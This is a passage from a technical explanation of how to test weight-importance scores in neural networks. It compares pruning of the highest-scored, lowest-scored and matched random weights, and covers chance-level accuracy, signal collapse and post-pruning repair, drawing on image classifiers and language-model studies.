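Comparing highest-scored with random pruning tests whether the weights that the score ranks highest matter more than typical weights. They clearly did on CIFAR100-10, where the normalised damage at 10 per cent pruning was 0.86 for the highest-scored weights and 0.09 for random ones.

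Comparing lowest-scored with random pruning tests the bottom of the ranking. The gaps are smaller here because randomly pruning 10 per cent of the weights does little damage, which leaves little room for improvement. On CIFAR100-10, accuracy was 73.6 per cent with lowest-scored pruning and 69.5 per cent with random pruning, with standard deviations across the five seeds of 2.4 and 2.1. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the difference of 4.1 points has a standard error of about 1.4, so it is probably real. On TinyImageNet-20, which splits the TinyImageNet images into 20 tasks, the accuracies were 45.8 and 44.8 per cent, with standard deviations of about 1.5. That difference could easily be noise, but it grew to 5.9 points when 20 per cent of the weights were pruned.

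The best evidence that the lowest-scored weights matter less than random ones comes from FEMNIST-20, a dataset of handwritten characters. The intact network's accuracy was 85.4 per cent. Removing the lowest-scored fifth of its weights reduced this to 81.6 per cent, while removing a random fifth reduced it to 43.5 per cent. The average accuracies were in the expected order at both fractions on all seven datasets other than the two versions of F-CelebA, where the results depend heavily on what counts as chance.

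When pruning the lowest-scored weights does less damage than pruning random ones, the gap shows that the score keeps vital weights out of the bottom group, but not that the weights in that group matter less than those in the middle. Suppose a score places all of a network's vital weights in the top tenth and orders the rest at random. The lowest-scored tenth then contains no vital weights, while a random tenth contains about a tenth of them. Pruning the lowest-scored tenth will therefore do less damage, even though the score ranks the ordinary weights at random. Such a score may still be enough for someone who only wants to make a network smaller.

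The comparison between highest-scored and lowest-scored pruning shows the largest difference but is the least informative, because a large gap could come from either end of the ranking. Konishi and colleagues use this comparison as their example when they conclude that the score works. Their random condition supports the conclusion better, because it shows that the score does better than random choice at both ends.

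Even the lowest-scored weights had some use, since deleting a tenth of them lowered the TinyImageNet-10 network's performance by 5.5 points. One likely reason is that the score ignores a weight's size, so some large weights can be among the lowest-scored.

The paper does not specify whether weights are ranked across the whole network or within each layer. This probably matters less for SPG's score than for a raw gradient, because dividing by each layer's standard deviation puts the layers on a common scale. It could still matter if some layers have many more extreme gradients than others, since a global ranking would take more weights from those layers than random pruning does. The paper also does not give the number of random selections per network. If there was only one, the spread in the random results mixes differences between networks with differences between random selections. Neither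 omission casts doubt on the main finding at the top of the ranking, where the differences are huge, but both make the smaller differences at the bottom harder to interpret.

### Reading the possible outcomes

The expected order is one of several possible results. In the table, "about the same" means the difference is no larger than the variation across seeds and random draws.

| Result | Likely reading |
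|---|---|
| Highest-scored pruning does the most damage, lowest-scored the least | The score finds important weights at the top and avoids them at the bottom, at this pruned fraction |
| Highest-scored about the same as random | The top of the ranking is no better than a random choice |
| Lowest-scored about the same as random | There is no sign that low-scored weights are safer to delete than others, or random pruning does too little damage for a difference to show |
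| Lowest-scored does the most damage, highest-scored the least | The score ranks weights backwards, or follows some other property that matters to the network |
| Highest-scored and lowest-scored both do more damage than random | Important weights lie at both ends, which often happens with signed scores |
| All three at chance | The pruned fraction is too large to separate the conditions |
| All three undamaged | The pruned fraction is too small, or the test is too easy |

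If pruning the highest-scored weights and pruning the lowest-scored weights both do more damage than random pruning, the first thing to check is whether the scores are signed. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), which studies methods that prune a network before training it, reports a related case. It inverted each method's ranking, deleting the weights rated most important, and then trained the remaining weights. As expected, accuracy fell for rankings by weight size and by two other scores, SNIP and SynFlow. For a fourth score, GraSP, it made no difference which end of the ranking was deleted. Deleting the weights with GraSP scores closest to zero improved accuracy, which suggests that the important weights were at both ends of the ranking. This test differs from the three-way comparison because it trains the network after pruning, but it supports the same remedy, which is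 to rank the weights by the absolute value of their scores and repeat the comparison.

Zhao and colleagues found a nearly reversed order, if we treat the amount a weight changed during training as its importance score. In both the 13-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of LLaMA-2, perturbing the least-changed weights did by far the most damage, while perturbing the most-changed weights did about as much as perturbing random ones. The researchers trained the larger version on 100,000 samples and then perturbed 5 per cent of its weights. Perplexity on Chinese text was about 74,600 for the least-changed weights, 8.0 for random ones and 7.7 for the most-changed. In the smaller version, with 3 per cent perturbed, the figures were about 272,800, 8.5 and 10.7.

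The researchers had predicted this collapse. They argued that further training on ordinary text should leave the weights behind basic language ability mostly alone, and they took the collapse as evidence that they had found those weights. Another possible explanation is that the least-changed group contains unusually large weights, and damaging large weights could be harmful whatever their role in language. The researchers measure change as a percentage of a weight's original value, so a large weight tends to change less than a small one that moves by the same amount. A random selection from the whole network cannot separate these explanations, because most of the weights in it are of ordinary size.

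When all three copies fail or all three survive, the result neither confirms nor refutes the score, and the researcher should try another fraction. Datta and colleagues found that deleting up to two weights per million did no consistent damage when they chose the weights by size alone or by gradient alone. This is a fair comparison with their own score, because deleting the same fraction of weights by that score caused a collapse. But size and gradient could still be useful scores, since either might do much better than random selection at 1 or 10 per cent.

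## What the random baseline must match

Pruning the highest-scored weights can do more damage than pruning random ones even if the score doesn't identify important weights, because the two groups may come from different layers or differ in magnitude. A matched random baseline reduces this problem by choosing random weights that are similar to the highest-scored ones in layer and magnitude.

### Layers and weight sizes

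Uniform random pruning gives every eligible weight the same chance of deletion, so every layer loses about the same share of its weights. High scores can be spread much less evenly across layers. In Datta and colleagues' 12-billion-weight model, they were concentrated in the last layer.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights in layer A and 9,000 in layer B. Removing a weight lowers accuracy by 0.1 points if it is in A and by 0.01 points if it is in B, whichever weight it is. Pruning the 1,000 highest-scored weights, 600 from A and 400 from B, lowers accuracy by 64 points. Pruning 1,000 weights uniformly at random removes about 100 from A and 900 from B, which lowers accuracy by 19 points. The difference is 45 points, even if the score ranks the weights within each layer at random. Random pruning that also removed 600 weights from A and 400 from B would lower accuracy by the same 64 points.

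Differences in weight size can also make the comparison misleading. For the same input, deleting a weight of 2 changes a unit's sum 20 times as much as deleting a weight of 0.1. Deleting large weights therefore tends to do more damage, however they were chosen. This may have affected the results when Zhao and colleagues perturbed the least-changed weights.

Researchers still publish comparisons with mismatched baselines. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) prunes whole components of the small 2019 language model GPT-2. Its weight-size condition removes the lowest-scored components from anywhere in the model, but its random condition removes a fixed share from each layer. A difference in results could therefore come entirely from how many components each condition removes from each layer.

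### A ladder of controls

Each baseline in this table is at least as strict as the one above it.

| Random baseline | How to draw it | What it equalises |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Draw the same total number from all eligible weights | Number of deletions |
| Matched by layer | Draw the same number from each layer | Number of deletions in each layer |
| Shuffled mask | Shuffle the targeted pattern of deletions within each layer | Number of deletions in each layer |
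| Matched by layer and size | Draw the same number from each band of weight sizes in each layer | Number of deletions in each layer and, roughly, the sizes of the deleted weights |

A pruning mask is a list with a 0 for each deleted weight and a 1 for each weight kept. Shuffling it within a layer is another way to match by layer, because it moves the deletions to random places without changing their number. But if the mask deletes 10 per cent of a layer, the shuffled mask will also delete about 10 per cent of the targeted weights, which slightly weakens the contrast between targeted and random pruning. Choosing the random weights only from those not targeted avoids this overlap, as long as enough of them remain.

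Each layer of a language model contains several weight matrices with different functions, so it is better to match the random baseline matrix by matrix, as Zhang and colleagues did.

The highest-scored and lowest-scored groups need separate random baselines because their weights can differ in both layer and size. A fully matched comparison therefore has at least four pruned copies of the network instead of three.

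How closely the random weights must match the scored weights depends on the claim being tested. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that a model relies on when it produces harmful text. They matched their random weights by matrix and size but let them come from different rows and units, because the location of the targeted weights was part of what they were testing. A claim that a score can pick out individual weights within a unit would need a stricter baseline, with random weights from the same units.

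### Shuffling masks before training

The best-known evidence that a score can succeed through per-layer counts alone comes from networks pruned before training, which is done to reduce the computation needed for training. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues used four main image classifiers: ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on small photographs, ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, and ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet.

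They tested four scores, deleting the weights that each one rated least important:

- SNIP uses |w·g|.
- GraSP estimates how deleting a weight would change the size of the network's gradients, in order to keep the weights that help the network learn quickly.
- SynFlow uses no training data. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input made entirely of ones, and multiplies each weight by the gradient of the total output.
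- The fourth score is the size of the weight.

These methods generally did better than uniform random pruning. On ResNet-18, random pruning could remove 20 per cent of the weights before the pruned network's accuracy after training fell below the full network's. SynFlow could remove 79 per cent and SNIP 89 per cent.

The researchers then shuffled each mask within its layers, which randomized the choice of weights but kept the number removed from each layer, and trained the networks again. Accuracy stayed the same or improved for all four scores, so the benefit came from how many weights each method removed from each layer.

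Before training, the weights are random numbers, so there is little reason to expect a large weight to be more useful than a small one in the same layer. But standard initialization gives some layers a wider spread of weights than others, so pruning the smallest weights removes a larger share from the layers with a narrow spread. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread, pruning by size did no better than random pruning.

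On some networks, shuffling SynFlow's mask within each layer improved the result, so SynFlow's choice of weights was worse than a random choice that pruned the same number from each layer. This happened because SynFlow tends to delete all the weights of a unit. In ResNet-18, at the pruned fraction examined most closely, SynFlow removed 69 per cent of the units, and shuffling reduced this to 3.5 per cent.

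*Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) independently reached the same conclusion. Rearranging the masks of three such methods within layers did not lower accuracy. Computing the scores from data with random labels and random pixels did not lower it either, which suggests that the scores contained little information from the training examples.

Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, measured how far the distribution of the remaining weights moved when they replaced a pruning method's mask with a random one. Depending on the score and network, uniform random pruning moved the distribution 2.7 to 6.1 times as far as shuffling the mask within layers did. They offer this as only a partial explanation of the immunity to shuffling, but it shows how poorly a uniform baseline can match the original method.

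### The inversion test

Frankle and colleagues inverted each score by deleting the weights it rated most important. On the main networks, this lowered accuracy for every score except GraSP. Keeping the weights that supposedly slow learning the most worked as well as keeping those that supposedly speed it up, which casts doubt on the reasoning behind GraSP. Inverting GraSP did lower accuracy on a small digit classifier, but they warn that results on such simple data often do not carry over to larger networks.

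SNIP and SynFlow thus passed the inversion test but failed the shuffling test. Shuffling revealed no useful information in their scores about individual weights within layers, even though deleting low-scored weights did less harm than either uniform random pruning or deleting high-scored weights. The shuffling test used only masks that removed low-scored weights, so it does not establish whether the number of weights removed from each layer also explains the damage from deleting high-scored ones.

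### Trained networks and later replications

After training, the weights in a layer are less interchangeable, so it should matter more which ones a method deletes. Frankle and colleagues therefore applied the same scores to trained networks, then trained them again after pruning. When they pruned by weight size, shuffling the mask was now clearly harmful. With the original mask, they could remove 73.8 per cent of ResNet-20's weights without reducing its accuracy, but with the shuffled mask they could remove only 49 per cent.

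The results for SNIP were less consistent. Shuffling its masks lowered accuracy noticeably on ResNet-18, slightly on ResNet-20 and hardly at all on VGG-16. Even in a trained network, then, most of a |w·g| score's advantage over uniform random pruning may come from how many weights it prunes from each layer. However, retraining can restore accuracy lost to shuffling, so shuffling might matter more in a three-way comparison, which has no retraining.

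In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) later made the same series of comparisons with different networks. They repeatedly trained image classifiers, deleted 20 per cent of the remaining weights, and reset the rest to their starting values. After 20 rounds, the maximum, about 1.2 per cent of the weights were left. They then shuffled the masks in three ways: across the whole network, with the same share deleted from every layer, and within each layer, keeping the number deleted from that layer the same.

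On ResNet-18 and VGG-11, shuffling within layers gave accuracy close to the original mask's, while the other two kinds of shuffling removed the mask's advantage. On a small vision transformer, even shuffling within layers gave much lower accuracy than the original mask. The results cover only one dataset of small photographs, but they suggest that how much the number of weights pruned in each layer matters depends on the type of network. Large language models are also transformers, so results from older image classifiers may be a poor guide to how a layer-matched baseline would perform on them.

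Some masks chosen early in training depend on individual weights. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) list SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow as failing checks such as shuffling, and report that their own method passes. It searches for a set of weights that work well together instead of scoring each weight alone. With 1.44 per cent of ResNet-20's weights left, it reached 80.3 per cent accuracy, against 67.7 per cent for SNIP. The comparison slightly favours the new method because it pruned the network after seven and a half passes through the training data, while SNIP pruned it before training.

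### A matched baseline in two language models

In the sycophancy study, Shapira and colleagues deleted 1,000 weights to make a model give in to users less often, and they matched the random weights to the targeted ones by both matrix and size. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They divided the weights of each matrix by absolute size into ten bands with equal numbers of weights, counted the targeted weights in each band, and drew the same number of other weights at random from that band.

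The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model gave in. The questions came from the same two datasets as the examples used to select weights, but the researchers did not use these questions in the selection.

| Model and kind of pressure | Intact | Targeted weights deleted | Random weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, same wording as in the selection examples | 57.4 | 37.5 | 57.4 |
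| Llama, user challenges the answer afterwards | 84.7 | 48.6 | 84.7 |
| Llama, user gives an argument | 89.7 | 55.4 | 89.3 |
| Qwen, same wording as in the selection examples | 51.3 | 29.4 | 50.8 |
| Qwen, user challenges the answer afterwards | 38.1 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen, user gives an argument | 72.1 | 45.5 | 72.6 |

The full study had 12 such tests for each model. Deleting the targeted weights lowered the rate by 17 to 38 percentage points, while deleting the random ones never changed it by more than 0.5 points, so the drop cannot be due simply to deleting 1,000 weights from those matrices.

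Neither targeted nor random pruning did much harm on 12 tests of general ability, which covered reading, knowledge, programming and learning from examples in the prompt. The largest drop after targeted pruning was 3.7 points, or six of 164 problems, for Qwen on a programming test. Qwen also lost 3.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The largest drop after random pruning was 2.4 points, for Llama on the same programming test.

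Deleting the targeted weights made both models defer less to users, but it also made them less likely to accept information from credible sources, even when the source was right and the model was wrong. When the researchers repeated the selection using claims from credible sources instead of users, 30 per cent of the selected weights in Qwen and 39 per cent in Llama were the same as before. A selection based on recalling facts shared 1 per cent or less with the original set.

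The researchers also repeated the original selection with newly sampled examples. On average, two such runs shared 70 per cent of their 1,000 weights in Qwen and 85 per cent in Llama, whereas two random sets of this size, drawn from billions of weights, would almost never share even one. The selection therefore depends only modestly on which examples the researchers use. The evidence that the selected weights matter comes from deleting them, not from this overlap, because a score that picked the largest weights would also choose the same ones every time.

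The main weakness of this baseline is its wide size bands. If the weights in a matrix follow a normal distribution, those in the top band are on average about 2.1 standard deviations from zero. If the targeted weights in that band were four standard deviations from zero, the random ones would typically be about half their size. Orgad and colleagues reduced this problem by using 20 bands with boundaries set from the sizes of the targeted weights, which makes the bands narrow where most of those weights lie. They also tried deleting the weights ranked just below the targeted ones. Neither this nor deleting the matched random weights reproduced the effect of deleting the targeted set.

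### How many random draws are needed

Shapira and colleagues drew one random set for each model, which is too few for a formal test based on the draws alone. If a researcher draws K matched random sets and the score is no better than matched random selection, each of the K + 1 sets, including the targeted one, is equally likely to do the most damage. The targeted set would then do the most damage by chance with probability 1/(K + 1). This is the smallest p-value possible in a one-sided test, which checks only whether the targeted set does more damage than the random sets.

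One draw cannot give a p-value below 0.5, and three cannot give one below 0.25. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes 19 draws, all of them less damaging than the targeted set. Reaching 0.01 takes 99. If some random sets do at least as much damage as the targeted set, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as much damage) / (K + 1).

With 19 random draws, a single set that does at least as much damage as the highest-scored weights raises the p-value to 0.10. A researcher who expects an occasional damaging draw should plan more than 19 draws.

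One random draw can still be informative when the gap is as large as it was in the sycophancy study. For luck to explain that result, other matched sets would have to lower the rate of giving in by tens of points, even though the one set tested in each model had almost no effect. That seems unlikely, but it depends on how much random sets vary, which only more draws can show. Even 19 draws may miss rare failures. If 15 per cent of random sets were damaging, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that none of the 19 was.

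Extra random draws take fairly little compute, because each one requires rerunning the tests but not recomputing the scores. But all the draws come from the same trained network, so they cannot replace tests on networks trained from different seeds.

### What matching on size takes away

Matching on size can also be too strict. Size belongs in a |w·g| score because deleting a larger weight is a larger change. If two weights both have a gradient of 0.1, but one is 2 and the other is 0.2, the first-order estimates of the effect of deleting them are 0.2 and 0.02. If those estimates are right, the score ranks the two weights correctly, entirely because of their sizes. A size-matched baseline would compare the first weight only with others of about the same size, so the test would not measure this part of the score's accuracy.

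A score that beats a layer-matched baseline but not a size-matched one may still be useful for predicting damage, but the result would suggest that its gradients add little information beyond the sizes of the weights. Pruning by size alone is a useful extra check, because if it does as much damage as pruning by |w·g|, there is little reason to compute gradients.

Running several baselines helps separate the effects of layer and weight size from other effects. Suppose uniform random pruning lowers accuracy by 5 points, layer-matched pruning by 12, pruning matched by layer and size by 30, and highest-scored pruning by 50. Highest-scored pruning then lowers accuracy by 45 points more than uniform pruning. Of these, 7 come from the layers the pruned weights are in and another 18 from the weights being large for their layer. The remaining 20 come from something else, such as the gradients or interactions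 among the pruned weights. The split is approximate because wide size bands leave some of the effect of size in the remaining 20 points.

Size matching causes a different problem at the bottom of a |w·g| ranking, where many weights are close to zero. The random weights matched to them are also close to zero, so deleting either group may do almost no damage, and a test that prunes a small fraction of weights will not show a difference between them. At the top of the ranking, there may be too few weights of matching size left for the random set. If a score selects 90 per cent of the largest weights in a matrix, the remaining 10 per cent cannot supply a random set with the same number of weights. When this happens, Orgad and colleagues take weights from neighbouring size bands, which keeps the number of deletions equal but makes the match in size less exact.

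## What accuracy near chance does and does not show

When Konishi and colleagues deleted the highest-scored 20 per cent of weights from a ten-class image classifier, its accuracy fell to 10.8 per cent. They note that this is almost the same as random guessing and take it as evidence that their score identifies important weights. Near-chance accuracy shows that a network has stopped working, but deleting weights that a score rates as unimportant can have the same result. The drop therefore needs closer examination before it is treated as evidence for the score.

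### Calculating chance

If a test set has the same number of examples in each of K classes, guessing gets 1/K of them right, which is 10 per cent for ten classes.

When classes are unequal in size, chance accuracy depends on how one guesses. Suppose 70 of 100 test photographs show cats and 30 show dogs. Tossing a coin for each one gets about 50 right. Guessing "cat" at random 70 per cent of the time gets about 58 right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Always answering "cat" gets 70 right, and always answering "dog" gets 30. None of these methods uses the photographs. The share of the largest class, here 70 per cent, is the safest value of chance for calculating normalised damage, because only accuracy above that level has to come from the input. A damaged network can still score well below this value if it predicts a less common class for every input.

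Random guessing also rarely scores exactly 1/K on a limited number of examples. If each guess has probability p of being right and there are n test examples, the standard error of the accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For ten equal classes and 1,000 test images, as in the test above, the standard deviation of a random guesser's accuracy is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. About 95 per cent of random guessers would score between 8.1 and 11.9 per cent, so a single network's accuracy of 10.8 per cent is consistent with random guessing.

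The 10.8% accuracy is an average over five networks. If all five guessed independently, the standard error of their average would be about 0.42 points, which puts 10.8% about 1.9 standard errors above chance, just short of the usual threshold for significance. This is weak evidence that the pruned networks kept a little of their ability.

### Constant answers

A broken network may give the same answer for every input instead of producing random answers. Its accuracy then depends only on how common that answer is in the test set.

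This probably happened in Konishi and colleagues' F-CelebA tests, where the network had to tell whether a celebrity was smiling. Each task uses photographs of one celebrity, 80 of them for testing. With two equally common answers and 80 photographs, the standard error of a random guesser's accuracy is 5.6 points, so the accuracies of five guessing networks should differ noticeably. But pruning the highest-scored 20 per cent of weights on F-CelebA-10 left an average accuracy of 38.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.0 across the five seeds.

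Since 31 out of 80 is 38.75 per cent, all five networks most likely gave the same single answer for every photograph, and that answer was right for 31 of them. The paper reports accuracies, not individual predictions, so this is an inference, but the other F-CelebA figures fit it too. When the pruned fraction was 10 per cent, the average accuracy was 39.0 per cent and the standard deviation was 0.6, which is what four networks with 31 right answers and one with 32 would produce.

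On F-CelebA-20, accuracy was 49.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 4.1 at both pruned fractions. Random guessing could produce an average this close to 50, but so could five networks that each gave the same answer for every photograph. The figures would match exactly if three networks always gave the answer that was right for 37 photographs and two always gave the answer that was right for the other 43. That would also explain why doubling the number of pruned weights did not change the result.

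If the classes in F-CelebA-10 do split 31 to 49, a network could score 61.3 per cent by always giving the more common answer. The intact network's 74.5 per cent would then be only 13 points better than a constant answer, but 24.5 points better than tossing a coin. Pruning a random 20 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy to 68.5 per cent, so the normalised damage is 0.24 if chance is taken as 50 per cent and 0.45 if it is taken as 61.3 per cent.

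A model that keeps giving the same answer can also score far below chance on questions where that answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues identified weights in LLaMA-2 that scored highly on Arabic text but were not among the extreme scores for five other languages. They set these weights to zero and tested the model on ArabicMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in Arabic. The average probability it gave to option A rose from 0.36 to 0.64, and its accuracy on questions whose right answer was not A fell from 25.6 per cent to 1.5 per cent. When the equivalent weights for Vietnamese were removed instead, accuracy on those questions was 26.7 per cent.

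A model that had lost all its Arabic but had no preference among the options would still get 20 to 25 per cent of these questions right, depending on the number of options, while a model that always picked A would get none. The 1.5 per cent is therefore mainly a sign that the damaged model nearly always picked A. The damaged model would probably have done very well on the questions the researchers left out.

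The test is also a poor measure of lost knowledge because the intact model did little better than guessing on these questions. The rise in perplexity on Arabic text, from 6.8 to as much as 135, is better evidence that deleting the weights damaged the model's Arabic. MMLU, the English-language exam, helps to show that the damage was selective. Accuracy on it was 42.5 per cent for the intact model, 39.3 without the Arabic weights and 39.7 without the Vietnamese ones.

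### Signal collapse

Saikumar and Varghese describe what they call signal collapse, one way that pruning can make a network give the same answer for every image. A network can tell two images apart only if they produce different activations. Pruning can shrink these differences from layer to layer until the activations in the last layers are nearly the same for every image.

The shrinkage starts within a single unit. Suppose a unit adds up three independent inputs, each with a variance of 1, using weights of 2, 1 and 1. (Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely a number varies.) The variance of the sum is 2² + 1² + 1² = 6. Deleting the two smaller weights reduces it to 4, so the unit's output varies less from one image to the next.

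Many image networks use batch normalisation, which should correct such changes in scale. It subtracts the average from each sum and divides by the standard deviation, so the next layer receives numbers on a standard scale. During training, the network computes these statistics from the current batch of images. Afterwards it uses stored values, which pruning does not update. In the example, the network still divides by the old standard deviation of √6, although the right value is now 2. The variance after normalisation is therefore 4/6, or about 0.67, when it should be 1.

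The next layer then receives inputs that vary too little, and because it has also lost some of its weights, its outputs vary even less. If every layer keeps 90 per cent of the variance it should have, about 7 per cent remains after 25 layers (0.9^25). Saikumar and Varghese measured the variance in MobileNet. It stayed close to that of the intact network throughout when 40 per cent of the weights were deleted, but fell below a tenth of the original after layer 22 when 90 per cent were deleted.

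They also examined the predictions of ResNet-20, which sorts small photographs into ten equally common classes. The intact network spread its predictions evenly over the classes. After they deleted 90 per cent of its weights, the network put more than 99.4 per cent of the images into a single class, and its accuracy was 11.8 per cent.

If stale statistics cause the collapse, updating them should undo some of it. Saikumar and Varghese ran 6,400 training images through each pruned network and replaced the stored averages and variances with new ones, without changing any trained weight. This recalibration raised ResNet-20's accuracy from 11.8 to 49.2 per cent. In ResNet-152, a much deeper network with 80 per cent of its weights deleted, accuracy on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet rose from 0.9 to 68.2 per cent.

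The deleted weights were the smallest in each network. In a three-way comparison scored by weight size, this would be lowest-scored pruning, which is supposed to do the least damage. Yet this pruning brought ResNet-152 to within a percentage point of chance accuracy, even though most of the ability that seemed lost was still present in the remaining weights. Near-chance accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the deleted weights were important.

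Signal collapse does not account for all of the damage, though. The intact ResNet-20 scored 91.6 per cent, so about half of its advantage over guessing was still missing after recalibration. Saikumar and Varghese call signal collapse the root cause of the lost accuracy, but elsewhere they describe it as one cause alongside the removal of critical weights. The second description fits their results better, especially since random pruning did far worse than pruning by size in their tests.

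These experiments also deleted far more weights than most three-way comparisons do. ResNet-20 still had 90.0 per cent accuracy after the smallest 40 per cent of its weights were deleted. But if large weights tend to get higher scores, pruning the highest-scored weights may cause the same problem with far fewer deletions. In the three-weight example, deleting only the largest weight reduces the variance from 6 to 2, a bigger reduction than deleting the other two together would cause.

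It is unclear whether signal collapse contributed to Konishi and colleagues' results. The original AlexNet has no batch normalisation, so stale statistics are unlikely to explain them. Activations can still lose their variation without batch normalisation, and the network would then be expected to give constant answers, as it apparently did on F-CelebA.

### What repairs reveal about collapsed networks

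Later repair studies found that networks with almost the same near-chance accuracy can differ greatly in how much they have lost. In *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026) deleted the smallest weights from several image classifiers and compared ways of restoring the classifiers without retraining. One method used recalibration alone. Another first adjusted each channel (the output of one filter) separately, because some channels had lost nearly all their variation while others in the same layer kept much of theirs.

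The method multiplies a channel's surviving weights by a factor that brings the channel's variance closer to its value in the intact network. It gives little or no boost to channels with almost no signal left, because boosting them would mostly amplify noise. In one test on ResNet-50, adjusting every channel fully gave 29.3 per cent accuracy, about the same as recalibration alone, while limiting the boost in this way gave 55.6 per cent.

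The table shows a selection of their results, all for datasets with ten classes.

| Network and dataset | Weights deleted | Intact accuracy (%) | After pruning | After recalibration | After channel repair and recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 70% | 93.3 | 10.9 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 93.3 | 10.0 | 28.0 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | 90% | 97.3 | 11.1 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
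| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 87.4 | 11.9 | 38.9 | 29.6 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 92.8 | 9.3 | 16.1 | 17.6 |

All five pruned networks scored within two points of chance, but after recalibration their accuracies ranged from 16 to 90 per cent. The first two rows come from the same network, with 70 per cent of its weights deleted in one case and 90 per cent in the other. Both versions scored near chance at first, but recalibration restored nearly all of the network's accuracy after the 70 per cent deletion and not after the 90 per cent deletion.

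In a follow-up paper, *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability*, Zhan, Hu and He (2026) kept the repair fixed and varied how the deletions were divided among layers. They pruned ResNet-50 to three levels on CIFAR-10, with two ways of dividing the deletions at each level. All six pruned networks scored exactly 10.00 per cent. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 in each class, so a network that gives the same answer for every image scores exactly 10.00 per cent, while one that guesses at random would do so only about 1.3 per cent of the time. These networks, too, were almost certainly each giving the same answer for every image. After the same channel repair, they scored between 33.9 and 79.9 per cent.

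With 90 per cent of the weights removed, changing only the sharing rule made a difference of almost 10 points in accuracy after repair. Accuracy was 70.2 per cent with a rule based on the shape of each layer and 79.9 per cent with one based on the relative sizes of the weights. The accuracies before repair did not indicate this difference.

Some networks barely recovered. After losing 90 per cent of its weights, DenseNet-121 scored 1.00 per cent on CIFAR-100, which is chance for 100 classes, and no repair brought it above 4.2 per cent. This suggests that pruning destroyed most of what the network needed, but does not prove it, because a better repair might succeed. For ResNet-50 on the same dataset, with 92.5 per cent of the weights deleted, the best repair reached 26.0 per cent, while a single pass of retraining on labelled images reached 71.5 per cent. But retraining is weaker evidence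 about what survived, because the network can relearn what it lost.

Recalibration is not available for most transformers, including large language models, because they compute normalisation statistics afresh for each input and have no stored values to update. In *STARFISH*, Maon, Melamed and Shamir (2026) instead repaired pruned vision transformers by training the remaining weights to reproduce the intact network's internal activations, using at most 9,000 unlabelled images. DeiT-B, pruned of its smallest 80 per cent of weights, reached 73.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet this way, compared with 81.7 per cent when intact. Training the same pruned network to match only the final outputs gave 60.1 per cent. Both methods change the weights, so the results show how easily a pruned network can be repaired, and only indirectly how much of its ability remained after pruning.

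### The floor effect

Accuracy near chance also makes it impossible to rank scores. Suppose that deleting the top 1 per cent of weights by one score reduces a network's accuracy to chance, while another score requires deleting the top 15 per cent. If a test deletes the top 20 per cent by each score, both pruned networks will be at chance, with a normalised damage of about 1, although the first score is far better at identifying weights the network needs. This is a floor effect, which occurs when a measure has reached its lowest practical value and cannot show further damage.

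Accuracy near chance also makes results look more precise than they are. When Konishi and colleagues deleted the highest-scored 10 per cent of weights on CIFAR100-10, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 8.5 points. At 20 per cent it was only 1.0, because the networks had all fallen close to chance.

The simplest remedy is to lower the pruned fraction until pruning by at least one of the scores leaves accuracy clearly above chance. A researcher who tests many fractions can also compare the scores by how many weights must be removed to halve the gap between the network's accuracy and chance.

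Another option is to measure the loss, which can keep rising after accuracy has stopped falling. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right class, averaged over examples. Two broken ten-class networks can both be right 10 per cent of the time but have different losses. If one gives every class a probability of 0.1, its loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the other always gives 0.999 to the same class and splits the remaining 0.001 equally among the other nine, its loss is about 8.2.

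These two networks have different losses because the second is more confident, but it has not lost more information than the first, since neither responds to its input. A higher loss may reflect only the confidence of a constant answer once loss exceeds the level of uniform guessing, so researchers should be wary of using it to decide which of two collapsed networks is more damaged. Loss is more useful at small pruned fractions, where it can reveal damage before any predictions change.

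Output divergence is also useful there. It measures how far the pruned network's probabilities have moved from the intact network's. A common version, which Maon and colleagues use, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one example it is

sum over classes of p · ln(p / q),

where p is the intact network's probability for a class and q is the pruned network's. If the intact network gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and the pruned one gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the prediction is still "cat" and accuracy has not changed, but the divergence is 0.23. Unlike loss, it needs no labels. But like other measures of output change, it also counts corrected mistakes as damage.

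When all the pruned copies have collapsed to near-chance accuracy, a researcher can apply the same repair to each and compare the distortion that remains. *Relative Repairability* (2026) does this, using the remaining distortion as a measure of the damage done by pruning.

### When a collapse is good evidence

A fall to near-chance accuracy after pruning the highest-scored weights is much more informative if the other pruned copies of the network remain accurate. Suppose pruning the highest-scored weights reduces accuracy from 90 per cent to 10, while pruning the lowest-scored weights reduces it only to 89 and pruning random weights matched by layer and magnitude reduces it to 85. If the matching is close, the researcher can conclude that the network, as trained, depends on the highest-scored weights far more than on similar groups with the same number of weights.

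This conclusion applies to the group as a whole. In a group of 10,000 weights, the collapse might come from 50 of them, and the other 9,950 might be harmless to delete. A quick test is to split the group at random and delete each half separately. The damage probably comes from a few weights if only one half causes a collapse, and is probably spread more widely if each half does moderate damage.

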